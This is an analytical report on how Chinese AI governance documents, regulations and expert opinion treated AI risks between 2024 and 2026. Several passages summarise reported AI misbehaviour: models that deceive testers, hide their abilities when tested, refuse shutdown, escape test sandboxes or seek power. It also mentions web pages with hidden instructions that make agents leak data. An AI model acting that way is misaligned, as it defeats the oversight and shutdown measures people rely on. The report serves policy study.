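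| Illegal content | The first application risk, with ideological security among the things at stake | Content risks; spread of deepfakes | Illegal output caused by attacks or bad training data; ideological security; cognitive warfare |
| Employment | Changes in "traditional views on employment" | Falling demand for traditional labour | Effects on social structure, as a derivative risk |
| Dependence on AI | Advice to users against addiction and complete reliance | Loss of independent learning and creativity; emotional dependence | Emotional dependence on companion robots, and manipulation by them |
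| Cyberattack | Easier and partly automatic attacks | Weaknesses inherited from open base models | A group of its own, including attacks that an agent starts by itself |
| Weapons misuse | Less skill needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Adds terrorists who obtain such knowledge through AI | Cyber weapons that attackers direct in plain language; research on guidelines for catastrophic risks |
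| Open-weight models | Flaws that spread when developers reuse a model | Adds criminals who train "malicious models" | Adds safety mechanisms that users can remove, and the lack of a universal repair |
| Deceptive behaviour | No entry | Not among the changes Sheehan and Singer describe | A fault of models, with reported cases |
| Loss of control | Future self-replication and power-seeking | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle on prevention | Adds self-improving AI; escape from control is a derivative risk |
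| Supply-chain cut-offs | Foreign limits on chips, software and tools | Supply-chain security among the governance measures | Adds cut-offs of services and foreign "technological monopoly" |

### Loss of control, from scenario to reported fault

TC260's 2024 framework puts uncontrollable AI last in its list of risks, after social discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. The one-sentence entry describes a self-aware AI that copies itself, seeks power and then tries to seize control from humans. It places this scenario in the future without indicating how likely it is.

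Version 1.0 offers a weak remedy for uncontrollable AI. A table at the end matches each risk with technical countermeasures, and the only one listed for this risk is to give AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, efficient emergency controls. Such controls might stop a faulty system in a power station, but they would do little about an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere. Version 1.0 also uses "loss of control" for something much more ordinary, in an entry on finance, energy, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where misuse or an outside attack makes a system fail.

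Version 2.0 retained the scenario and added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, The Straits Times reports. Developers who test each new model could miss a danger if such a leap happened without warning between tests. TC260 also added a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, to the four from 2024.

An appendix on trustworthy AI began by demanding a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 proposed "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically. These measures, which Sheehan and Singer describe, address a runaway system more directly than the 2024 remedy did, but they work only if the system doesn't interfere with them.

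The official commentaries on version 2.0 were more dramatic than the framework. The CAC published expert commentary that included references to AI "breaking loose" and to human survival. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the agency's website that the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. China Daily reports that Wang called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance and said the framework should protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

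Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in another explainer that the new edition had brought AI's "existential risks" into policy considerations. Hong's examples were the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Either could be a catastrophe without ending humanity, so Hong uses "existential" more loosely than the usual definition. Both commentators are scholars, but Wang's explainer appeared on the regulator's website, which means the CAC was content for Chinese readers to connect its framework with human survival.

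TC260's 2026 framework addresses loss of control in several places. The preface first describes AI agents that carry out tasks, automated cyberattacks, and dangers that spread from computer networks into the physical world. Looking further ahead, TC260 says that AI has already begun to accelerate its own development, with models that learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better one, which can in turn build a better one still. TC260 calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control. Version 1.0 has no such passage.

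The next page contains the new call for research on consensus guidelines for AI's catastrophic risks, a single clause in a long paragraph of aims. TC260 doesn't define "catastrophic", name a threshold or set a deadline, and it asks only for research on guidelines, not their adoption. Using the word is still a change from the 2024 edition, which described weapons of mass destruction and a machine takeover without it.

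Some of the new language comes from the leadership. In the preface, TC260 promises to look for answers to the four questions that Xi posed at WAIC. The principle on loss of control repeats Xi's list of safeguards and ends with his demand for human control. TC260 had written about uncontrollable AI well before any top leader discussed it in public. But in 2026 it was partly following Xi, so this passage is weaker evidence of what its experts think.

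The treatment of deception is more the drafters' own work. TC260 lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" among the faults of models. It says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, gain unauthorised access, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry refers to industry reports of models that refused to shut down, concealed their abilities once they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. According to TC260, such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can control and interrupt AI, and whether they can trust safety tests.

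The 2026 entry differs from the 2024 scenario in its explanation as well as its timing. The 2024 scenario involved a self-aware machine that wants power, whereas the model in the 2026 entry may not want power and breaks the rules to finish its task or get a better test result. TC260 lists this behaviour right after hallucinations, unreliable safety mechanisms and attacks that smuggle instructions into a model's input. On that view, deception is an engineering defect that developers can look for and try to repair. It is also more worrying in practice than the 2024 scenario, because a model that resists shutdown could defeat the circuit breakers proposed in 2025.

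TC260 separately classifies agents that attack computer systems on their own initiative as an application risk. It says that in serious cases they could cause large-scale network incidents without warning. Robots can also get out of control, and an ordinary fault in one could become a systemic risk by spreading through a warehouse, a factory or a fleet of vehicles until the whole system stops.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and open models

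Version 1.0 already covered weapons misuse in some detail, unlike deception. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It told developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets, and providers to trace how people use their systems.

Sheehan and Singer rightly find that version 2.0 discusses weapons in more detail. In that version, TC260 warned that extremists and terrorists might get knowledge about weapons through systems that look up documents while they answer. But version 1.0 already included, in almost the same words, the countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote, which is to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. Concern about weapons did deepen in 2025, but less than their account suggests. OhmyNews finds that version 3.0 covers all the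 catastrophic risks under discussion in the United States, along with many that American documents leave out.

The treatment of cyberattacks has changed more. The 2024 framework listed them as one of five "cyberspace risks", and described attackers using AI to find weaknesses, crack passwords and write phishing emails. The 2026 framework gives them their own group of risks. TC260 now expects that people with little technical skill will be able to launch complex attacks by describing what they want, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail altogether. It also warns that countries and organisations with weaker AI would fall behind in defence. These worries are about ordinary crime and espionage as much as catastrophe, and they follow a year in which AI models quickly became better at cyberattacks.

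TC260 has become more critical of open-weight models but has not turned against them. Version 1.0 noted that flaws in a base model spread to the products built on it, but also recommended open-source release as a way to share AI technology. Sheehan and Singer consider Version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warned that criminals could train "malicious models", but its proposed remedy, better assessment of how flaws spread, was limited.

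Version 3.0 adds that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and that its developers cannot repair every copy. But in the same entry, TC260 also criticises closed models for having rules that are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. The entry may be technically sound, but it also suits China's industry, because Chinese companies release many of the leading open models while American companies keep their best models closed.

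### What stayed and what grew

Coverage of the older concerns did not shrink as the frameworks added new ones. The inherent class grew from 13 entries in 2024 to 17 in 2026, and only one of the 17 is about models that deceive or disobey. Most of the growth was in data entries, which rose from four to seven. Part of that change came from reorganization, as TC260 split one old entry on bad and poisoned training data and merged two others. The rest came from new subjects. One is output that contains false information about a real person. Another is synthetic data, which AI generates for training and which can reinforce errors until a model's performance declines.

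Bias still has its own entry among the inherent risks. The 2024 text named discrimination by ethnicity, religion, nationality and region. The 2026 entry is more technical and attributes unfair results to the choice of features and weights as well as to poor data. Separate entries cover prejudice in training material and in its labels. The treatment of privacy is also more specific, as TC260 now warns that private information can be hidden in a model's parameters and leak when someone coaxes it out or attacks the model.

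The discussion of employment was strengthened most between 2024 and 2025. The first edition said only that AI was changing industries and traditional views on "employment, fertility, and education", which might disturb the social order. Its concern was stability, and a reader could miss the reference to jobs. Version 2.0 explicitly described falling demand for traditional labour, which TC260 attributed to labour's declining value as a factor of production. The same edition expanded the sections on weapons and loss of control, which suggests that TC260 was adding catastrophic risks to its social concerns rather than replacing them.

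Wang Lihong repeated the concern in September 2026 in words close to those of 2025, Global Times reported. Version 3.0 itself lists AI's impact on the structure of human society among the derivative risks.

The frameworks' coverage of dependence on AI also expanded. The 2024 edition only gave advice, for instance that users should protect minors from addiction and that key sectors should not rely completely on AI for decisions. The 2025 edition warned of damage to people's ability to learn, do research and create independently, and of emotional dependence on humanlike systems. In 2026 TC260 extended these warnings to companion and care robots, which it said might manipulate people emotionally or violate their physical boundaries.

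The frameworks also continue to prioritize development. In the first edition, TC260 promised to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and the 2026 text still calls innovation the first priority. The newer edition supports it more concretely by recommending regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes. These are legal arrangements, unlike the testing sandboxes from which some models escaped. OhmyNews reports that the scheme exempts companies from liability under certain conditions. A government mainly afraid of catastrophe would probably not begin its principles with tolerance for error, although sandboxes can also give regulators an early look at a dangerous product.

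The officials who presented version 3.0 on state television talked about ordinary compliance. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technical support centre said that regular professional testing was lacking for polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails, and that coordination was weak where AI overlaps with data security and personal information. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system of self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties and spot checks by regulators.

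Both officials work for bodies listed as drafters in the release notice, and neither mentioned self-improving AI or catastrophic risks in the published remarks, whereas the previous year's commentators had written about human survival. Part of the difference is that scholars explaining a text can dwell on its boldest ideas, while officials have to get companies to apply it. Still, the difference suggests that the people responsible for the framework see its main use in everyday supervision.

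### Addition, and a change of order

TC260 has added deceptive models, self-improvement and catastrophic risk to the framework's catalogue of risks, and the 2026 edition still lists bias, privacy leaks, illegal output and foreign supply cut-offs. The principle on when the state should act has also gained a reference to human survival and development that was missing in 2024. Science and Technology Daily had already reported this concern in 2025.

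By 2026, TC260 had moved the idea of national sovereignty from the framework's opening aims to its appendix on trustworthy AI. The opening aims of version 1.0 include a promise to safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests. The same passage in 2026 has the clause on catastrophic risks instead, so concern about those risks appears to have displaced the promise. But OhmyNews found respect for national sovereignty, and a right not to be forced to take sides, in the appendix.

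The order of the application risks changed meaningfully between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 list begins with the safety of information and content, the subject closest to the CAC's traditional work. The 2026 list begins with agents, followed by robots and cyberattacks, and political content comes later. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng attributes the change to AI's move from answering questions to performing tasks, which means that what an agent does in cyberspace now has effects in the physical world.

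Most of the risks TC260 lists for agents are near-term computer security problems, such as stolen credentials, misunderstood instructions, hijacked tools and false information in an agent's memory. Agents also have their own appendix, which runs to about nine pages in the Chinese text, while all the derivative risks together take up about two. According to OhmyNews, the appendix says companies should give every agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, require human approval for risky operations, and withdraw an agent's credentials when it is taken out of service. OhmyNews compares this to how a firm manages its staff.

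Such measures could also limit the damage from a more capable system that tried to escape control. Companies need the same permissions, approvals and records to stop an agent from deleting their files by mistake, so the drafters did not have to decide how likely an escape attempt was. This is probably why loss of control has become easier to write into Chinese policy. In a May 2026 policy, the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents, and work on a mandatory safety standard has begun, Outlook India reports.

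## What binding rules, standards and employment policy address

Companies must obey the CAC's regulations but may ignore TC260's frameworks. The regulations are therefore better evidence of the state's priorities, since every duty costs companies money and takes up officials' time. By late 2026, nearly all the duties Chinese regulators had placed on AI companies concerned near-term harms. Neither the agent policy nor the planned standard yet gives developers a specific test for loss of control.

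### Five regulations on AI services

The CAC has issued five main regulations on AI services since 2021, each of them jointly with other agencies.

| Regulation | Harms | Main duties | Enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (in force March 2022) | Manipulated feeds, addiction, unfair pricing, pressure on couriers | Register influential algorithms; let users switch off personal recommendations | CAC with the industry, police and market regulators |
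| Synthetic media (January 2023) | Deepfakes, fraud, false news | Label realistic fakes; verify users' identities | CAC with the industry and public security ministries |
| Generative AI (August 2023) | Subversive or otherwise illegal output, discrimination, privacy breaches | Use lawful training data; remove illegal output; pass an assessment and register | CAC with six other agencies |
| Labelling (September 2025) | People mistaking AI content for real content | Add visible labels and hidden metadata; platforms check uploads | CAC with three other agencies |
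| Companion services (July 2026) | Emotional dependence, suicide, harm to minors | Intervene in crises; offer modes for minors; give minors no virtual partners | CAC with four other agencies |

Under the three oldest regulations, a company has to register if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A simple chatbot may therefore have to register while a far more capable model in a laboratory does not. The 2023 measures do not cover organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Chinese legal scholars and company experts argued in a 2025 *Science* article, summarised in AI Safety in China (2025), that this focus on service providers helps innovation because it exempts research and the open-source release of models.

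It also leaves a gap, because a model may be dangerous well before anyone sells access to it. The models that got past their sandboxes in 2026 did so during tests. The AI ethics review rules that the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026 do apply at an earlier stage. They require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to examine projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a further round of expert review. AI Safety in China reports that the ministry removed a loophole in the draft, which had asked for committees only "where conditions permit". But these requirements are procedural and set no limit on what a model may be able to do.

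The effects of the older rules are easy to see in how models handle political content. In tests cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, or repeated official positions.

The CAC's rules on companion services address a newer harm. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and the final version on 10 April 2026. The draft covered all humanlike AI, but the final version covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction and exempts tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user has thoughts of suicide. The final version instead requires the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or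 emergency contact. AI Safety in China had expected the CAC to drop requirements that companies would find hard to meet at scale.

The CAC took the opposite approach for children. Companies must offer separate modes for different age groups, get a parent's consent for users under 14, and shield minors from content that might lead them to copy unsafe behaviour or feel extreme emotions. They may not offer minors virtual partners, family members or other intimate relationships. With this ban, the state has accepted the loss of part of a market to prevent psychological harm to individual users. But the CAC encourages companion services for elderly care and childcare.

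Regulators also continue to raise the penalties for familiar harms. On 29 July 2026 the CAC released a draft law on cyberbullying that would require platforms to trace, remove and report abuse created or spread with AI. Reuters' *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* puts the maximum fine at 10 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum in the regulation on recommendation algorithms. The CAC could also shut down a website or revoke a business licence.

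### Deception and self-replication drop out of the generative AI standard

The 2023 measures specify what companies' chatbots must not produce but give few details on how to test for it. TC260 supplied those details in February 2024 in its basic security requirements for generative AI. The document also advised developers to watch for deception and self-replication, and mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons.

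The document later became a national standard, without the advice. According to AI Safety in China (2025), TC260's drafters removed the advice from the public draft about a year before the Standardization Administration of China released the final version on 25 April 2025, and they did not restore it. The final standard's 31 risks cover violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and problems specific to certain fields.

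Companies have to deal with these 31 risks at each stage of a model's life, by filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model, monitoring users' prompts and filtering the answers. Two companion standards cover training data and the human annotation of examples. The annotation standard sets a minimum of 200 data points for each risk, but cuts the share of annotations that must concern security from 30 to 3 per cent. All three standards took effect in November 2025. They are formally "recommended", but providers must hand over keyword lists and test sets when they register, so in practice companies treat them as compulsory.

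TC260 may have had a practical reason for the deletion. An assessor can count how often a chatbot insults an ethnic group, whereas the 2024 advice on self-replication included no test. Still, a few months after leaving self-replication out of the draft standard, TC260 published its first framework, which included the loss-of-control scenario. The committee was willing to name the risk in a voluntary document, but it limited the standard that companies had to follow to risks in models already on sale.

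### Emergency plans without loss of control

A similar split appeared in September 2025. On the 22nd, in the same month as it made preventing loss of control a principle of its framework, TC260 issued practical guidelines for AI emergencies, which AI Safety in China describes. They cover three types of incident:

- harmful or illegal content, which includes an AI system that shares hacking techniques;
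- leaks, tampering and other breaches of data security;
- cyberattacks on AI systems, for instance to alter a model or put a service out of action.

TC260 grades an incident by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The highest of its four levels includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the second includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. It advises companies to prepare response teams and drills, monitor their systems, suspend or retrain a model when necessary, and report significant incidents to regulators.

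The guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention loss of control. But they implement part of Xi's April 2025 call for emergency response, and a company that has practised shutting down a service and phoning a regulator would be better prepared for an agent that ignores instructions. The guidelines are therefore useful preparation for more serious accidents, but weak evidence that officials expected such accidents.

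The National People's Congress Standing Committee added AI to the Cybersecurity Law a month later. The new Article 20, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and *anquan* supervision. The article is in the law's chapter on state support and creates no new duties for developers.

### How OpenClaw made agents a regulatory problem

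TC260 set up a separate standards group for AI on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group on emerging technologies had handled AI along with subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the new group. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT-CC, CAICT, a research institute of the public security ministry and a state centre for evaluating information security. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting on 31 March.

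TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days later, were more modest:

1. grading AI applications by their security risks;
2. assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
3. humanlike companion services;
4. agents;
5. guardrails for AI systems;
6. data security and personal information.

None of the six is specifically a standard for frontier risks. The item on agents was the most likely to lead to one, and by then officials had a pressing reason to deal with agents, as OpenClaw's popularity had prompted a series of warnings since February. The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of risky versions, and CNCERT-CC described web pages with hidden instructions that could make an agent leak data. The state security ministry published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after Chinese users' nickname for OpenClaw, and warned that the tool could spread misinformation.

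These warnings concerned attackers, careless users and faulty software. On 1 July, TC260 turned its own advice into a practice guideline that covers an agent from assessment and deployment to decommissioning, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

A 90-page TC260 report on agents, also from spring 2026, went further. It sorts 11 threats by four agent abilities: perceiving, planning, remembering and acting. Most are operational problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But TC260 also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which *AI Safety in China* interprets as a sign of some concern about losing human control. The committee suggested eight new standards, beginning with a general security framework.

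### What "operational loss of control" means in the agent policy

The policy on AI agents of 8 May 2026 is the best evidence that Chinese rules give some attention to loss of control. The CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued it as "implementation opinions", a type of document that directs officials and announces further rules. Its eighth point calls for research to guard against "data poisoning, privacy leakage, algorithm tampering, system vulnerabilities, and loss of operational control", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026).

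The surrounding points show that the agencies were concerned about agents acting beyond what their users had authorised. They distinguish decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent may take alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent does and the final say over its autonomous decisions. An agent that pays a bill without permission would break this rule, as would one that deletes the wrong files. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an unnamed official of the agency similarly traced three dangers to agents' high autonomy and wide permissions: privacy leaks, operations beyond an agent's authority, and *xingwei shikong* (行为失控), or out-of-control behaviour.

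The extinction scenario instead assumes an AI system that people can no longer switch off. A user's right to make the final decision would not protect against such a system, because that right works only while the agent obeys. The policy does not describe a scenario of this kind, but its opening principles mention "systemic risks", and it calls for ways to intercept and block agents so that their failures do not spread.

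The Straits Times reports that the policy requires developers to improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, but the original wording is weaker. In the bilingual text from the China newsletter Sinocism, this is a research goal, listed under "Improve agent toolchains" in a chapter on the foundations for development. The tools are supposed to catch "non-compliant" behaviour, which could be anything from a privacy breach to an attempt to avoid shutdown.

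The firmer requirements depend on the sector. In sensitive fields and key industries, the CAC and the responsible regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and apply requirements for filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the policy relies on companies to assess themselves and on platforms to manage the agents they host. A weak agent that approves loans could therefore face stricter rules than a powerful one that writes software in an office. This sector-based approach is sensible for limiting damage to banks and hospitals, but it is poorly suited to finding the models most likely to escape control.

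Older concerns also remain prominent. The agencies want agents to follow "mainstream societal values", and they warn against exploiting users with algorithms and making children or elderly people emotionally dependent. They address supply-chain security in a separate point.

Geopolitechs concludes that catastrophic risk isn't at the centre of the policy, and attributes this to more than regulators' habits. It says many Chinese experts think the scenarios that worry Americans assume agents with "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". They argue that in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and turn it off. This argument is convincing for an agent that runs on an ordinary company account, but less so for a model that can find flaws in the software enforcing those limits. Wang Lihong of the CAC raised that problem four months after the policy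 came out.

The agencies also had a strong reason not to slow the spread of agents. The policy carries out the State Council's "AI Plus" programme, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of agents, intelligent devices and similar applications by 2027. Most of the policy's later sections promote the use of agents in areas such as factories, hospitals, courts and public security.

### A mandatory standard for agents by the end of 2027

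On 27 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China ordered a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for agent applications, a step that could be legally much stronger than those before it. The project is the first of 29 listed in the agency's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). Most of the others concern physical products such as woodworking machines, farm trailers and electric wheelchairs, so administratively the agency is treating agents as another type of product that must be safe before people use it.

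The drafters have 18 months, until December 2027, which is the longest period for any project in the notice. TC260 is responsible for the technical work under the CAC. China Mobile, CNCERT-CC and an electronics standards institute lead the drafting and must also produce an English version. The standard will apply to agents offered to the public, and regulators will be able to use it to decide which products may enter the market, according to SESEC's *SAC Approves Key Mandatory Standards involving Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* (2026).

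TC260's other projects on agents give some idea of the likely content. One standard proposed in spring 2026 would apply the rules for original data equally to the summaries and memories an agent derives from it. The standard would also require two human checks, where necessary, for high-impact uses such as critical infrastructure, state bodies and automated high-risk operations, as SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026) describes. On 29 July TC260 opened a two-week consultation on a guide to how agents interact with one another and with outside tools.

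MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) argues that the mandatory standard would extend Chinese AI governance from content and training data to systems that act autonomously. Regulators would then deal with a new kind of harm, mainly harmful actions rather than harmful words, but most harmful actions by agents are far from catastrophic. A stronger sign of concern about catastrophe would be a rule that stopped a company from releasing a model, or even training it further, once tests found that it could copy itself or resist shutdown. As planned, the standard covers applications for the public, so it would not apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

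### The AI Law and the experts' drafts

China still has no general AI law. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would prepare a draft and repeated the plan in 2024. In 2025 it promised only to advance "legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the expert drafts, argued in two newspaper essays that the plan had changed rather than stalled. On this account, lawmakers would first add AI clauses to other laws and issue small, targeted regulations, and pass a comprehensive law later.

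Officials sounded more eager to legislate on AI in 2026. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that justice minister He Rong promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation, as a way to foster innovation while guarding against risks. The State Council's plan for the year called for faster progress on this legislation. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that in May vice minister Wu Zeng listed "comprehensive legislation" on AI among the year's priorities. An economist told the newspaper that the main problems were technology ethics, algorithmic discrimination and data security.

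Two articles in state media in April 2026 also openly argued against a unified law, saying that conditions were "not ripe" and that a rigid statute could not keep up with the technology. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* takes a milder position, proposing rules for individual sectors first and a national law when conditions allow. Its priorities for the next three to five years include data circulation, algorithm registration, legal liability and international cooperation, but not extreme risk.

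Extreme risk is more prominent in two of the three expert drafting efforts. In early 2026, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed ten changes for the fourth version of their model law. One would require developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products run, to monitor, assess and use technical measures to prevent systemic and catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Another would extend these duties to AI agents. If the legislature adopted these changes, Chinese developers would have a legal duty that explicitly concerns catastrophe.

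The group at the China University of Political Science and Law made a similar argument in an article on research topics in AI law. It wrote that as AI becomes more capable, risks change from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", and it asked for technical safety standards, warning mechanisms, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. AI Safety in China reported that Chinese state media shared the article widely, and its view is that a future law is now more likely to cover such risks.

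A third group, at Nanjing University, released a much shorter draft in April 2026. It would ban terrorist uses of AI, harm to national security, large-scale unlawful surveillance and discrimination, and the manipulation of minors. Its high-risk class includes AI in hospitals, courts, schools, finance and employment, as well as systems whose capacity for automated decisions, mass distribution or "social mobilization" could cause systemic risk. None of the scholars' drafts has legal force. The scholars agree that the state should regulate large-scale risk, but differ on whether to start from a model's power or its use.

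### Jobs: training, targets and a few rulings

Job protection has developed mostly outside AI regulation. None of the five regulations on AI services requires a company to consider redundancies before it replaces people with software. The regulation on recommendation algorithms requires companies to respect the rights of couriers and other platform workers to pay and rest when algorithms assign orders and set working hours. This protects workers managed by an algorithm, who face a different problem from workers replaced by AI.

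The replacement of workers by AI became a subject of national policy in 2025. In its August opinions on the AI Plus programme, the State Council called for assessments of AI's risks to employment, more training in AI skills, and support for innovation that creates jobs. In October the Central Committee addressed the effects of new technology on employment in its recommendations for the next Five-Year Plan and called for better monitoring and early warning. In January 2026 the human resources ministry said it would issue a policy document on AI and jobs.

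These measures assign duties to officials and training centres rather than to AI developers. They are also in tension with the adoption target in the same AI Plus document, because a local government that hurries to spread AI agents through its factories and offices may speed up the job losses it is supposed to monitor.

The Labour Contract Law, which dates from 2008, protects workers more directly. An employer may dismiss someone if "objective circumstances" have changed so much that the contract can no longer be carried out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published an arbitration case about a worker who had collected map data by hand. The company had switched to automated collection with AI, closed the worker's department and dismissed the worker under this clause. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful because introducing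 AI was the company's own business decision, not an unforeseeable event.

The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court publicised a similar ruling in spring 2026. The employer had offered a worker who checked the output of AI models another post at much lower pay, then ended the contract. The court sided with the worker. Chinese courts don't have to follow earlier rulings, but authorities publish such "typical cases" to guide judges and employers.

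Both decisions make it more expensive to dismiss someone because of AI, and they encourage employers to retrain staff or offer them reasonable alternatives. They don't prevent a company from automating the work. An employer can still leave posts empty when people resign or retire, and a rule on dismissal doesn't help graduates who haven't been hired.

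## What advisers, think tanks and researchers say and study

In 2021 a committee that advises China's science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the committee, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). A vice minister of science made the same point at the British AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Xi used almost the same words in July 2026. Scholars were writing about human control of AI for a Chinese ministry five years before Xi's speech, though he may not have taken the phrase from the committee, since "controllable" had been an official slogan since 2017.

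### How an expert's idea reaches officials

Singer and colleagues explain that academics are among the main people who convey policy ideas in China. They supply technical expertise, report on foreign debates and advise senior Party leaders. University presidents are usually Party officials, so research priorities rarely differ much from national ones.

Some scientists have briefed the leadership directly. Gao Wen presented on AI to Xi and other top leaders in 2018, and Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo in April 2025. In late 2023 Gao wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) notes that Gao named the "extinction of humanity" as a risk of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute for general AI, raised the risk of losing control in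 a speech to delegates of China's top political advisory body. These audiences were officials and Party members, whereas most earlier warnings came at AI conferences.

An idea may also reach officials as a slogan. In 2024 Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory proposed the "45-degree law", under which safety should improve as fast as capability. The name refers to the diagonal line on a graph of one against the other. A year later Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the economic planning agency, praised the law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety, but he did not announce any rule based on it.

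Expert opinion is related to official policy but is not the same thing. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that prominent scientists generally avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote. They have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. Some may talk about AI safety mainly to look farsighted. Logogram doubts that the scientists' warnings are staged for foreigners, because most of those it collected come from Chinese platforms and speeches to Chinese audiences, and were not promoted in English.

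The gap between scholars and the state is widest on the power to stop AI development. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that future superintelligent systems could threaten human existence. Zhou wants a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou also concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. A scholar of international relations at Tongji University argues that the state should classify existential risk from AI as a matter of national security (Concordia AI). Party leaders already take national security seriously, but this classification could also put people who look mainly for foreign enemies in charge of the issue.

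### Warnings about extinction, deception and self-improvement

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has spoken about extinction more often and more directly than almost any other Chinese scientist. In July 2023, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI risks causing human extinction in both the short and the long term. Zeng argues that nobody has given a superintelligent machine a practical reason to protect people, and that finding one may take decades. In a 2024 interview, Zeng said that such a machine would see humans "as humans see ants". In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said that scientists still had no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. MIRI quotes all three remarks.

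In the slides for a talk, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng presents risk prevention as the passive part of the task and better coexistence with machines as the active part, and doesn't conclude that people must dominate machines forever. One long-term danger on the slides is an AI that evolves to exploit human limitations in pursuit of its goals.

Andrew Yao was just as blunt at WAIC in 2024, when he said that people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". He thought either the machines or malicious people could cause the destruction. In June 2025 he stressed that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. Xi had publicly praised Yao's scientific work the year before, so Yao has evidently kept official favour despite these views.

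Zheng Nanning spoke publicly about frontier safety for the first time at WAIC in July 2025, three months after lecturing the Politburo. He said that AI was showing a capacity to improve itself and that, once it ran its own training, its progress could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies and countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage but would weaken human oversight. TC260's 2026 framework describes self-improving AI in very similar terms, but other scientists were making the same argument by then, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Zheng influenced the drafters. State media did not publish the Politburo lecture, so outsiders don't know whether it contained the same warning.

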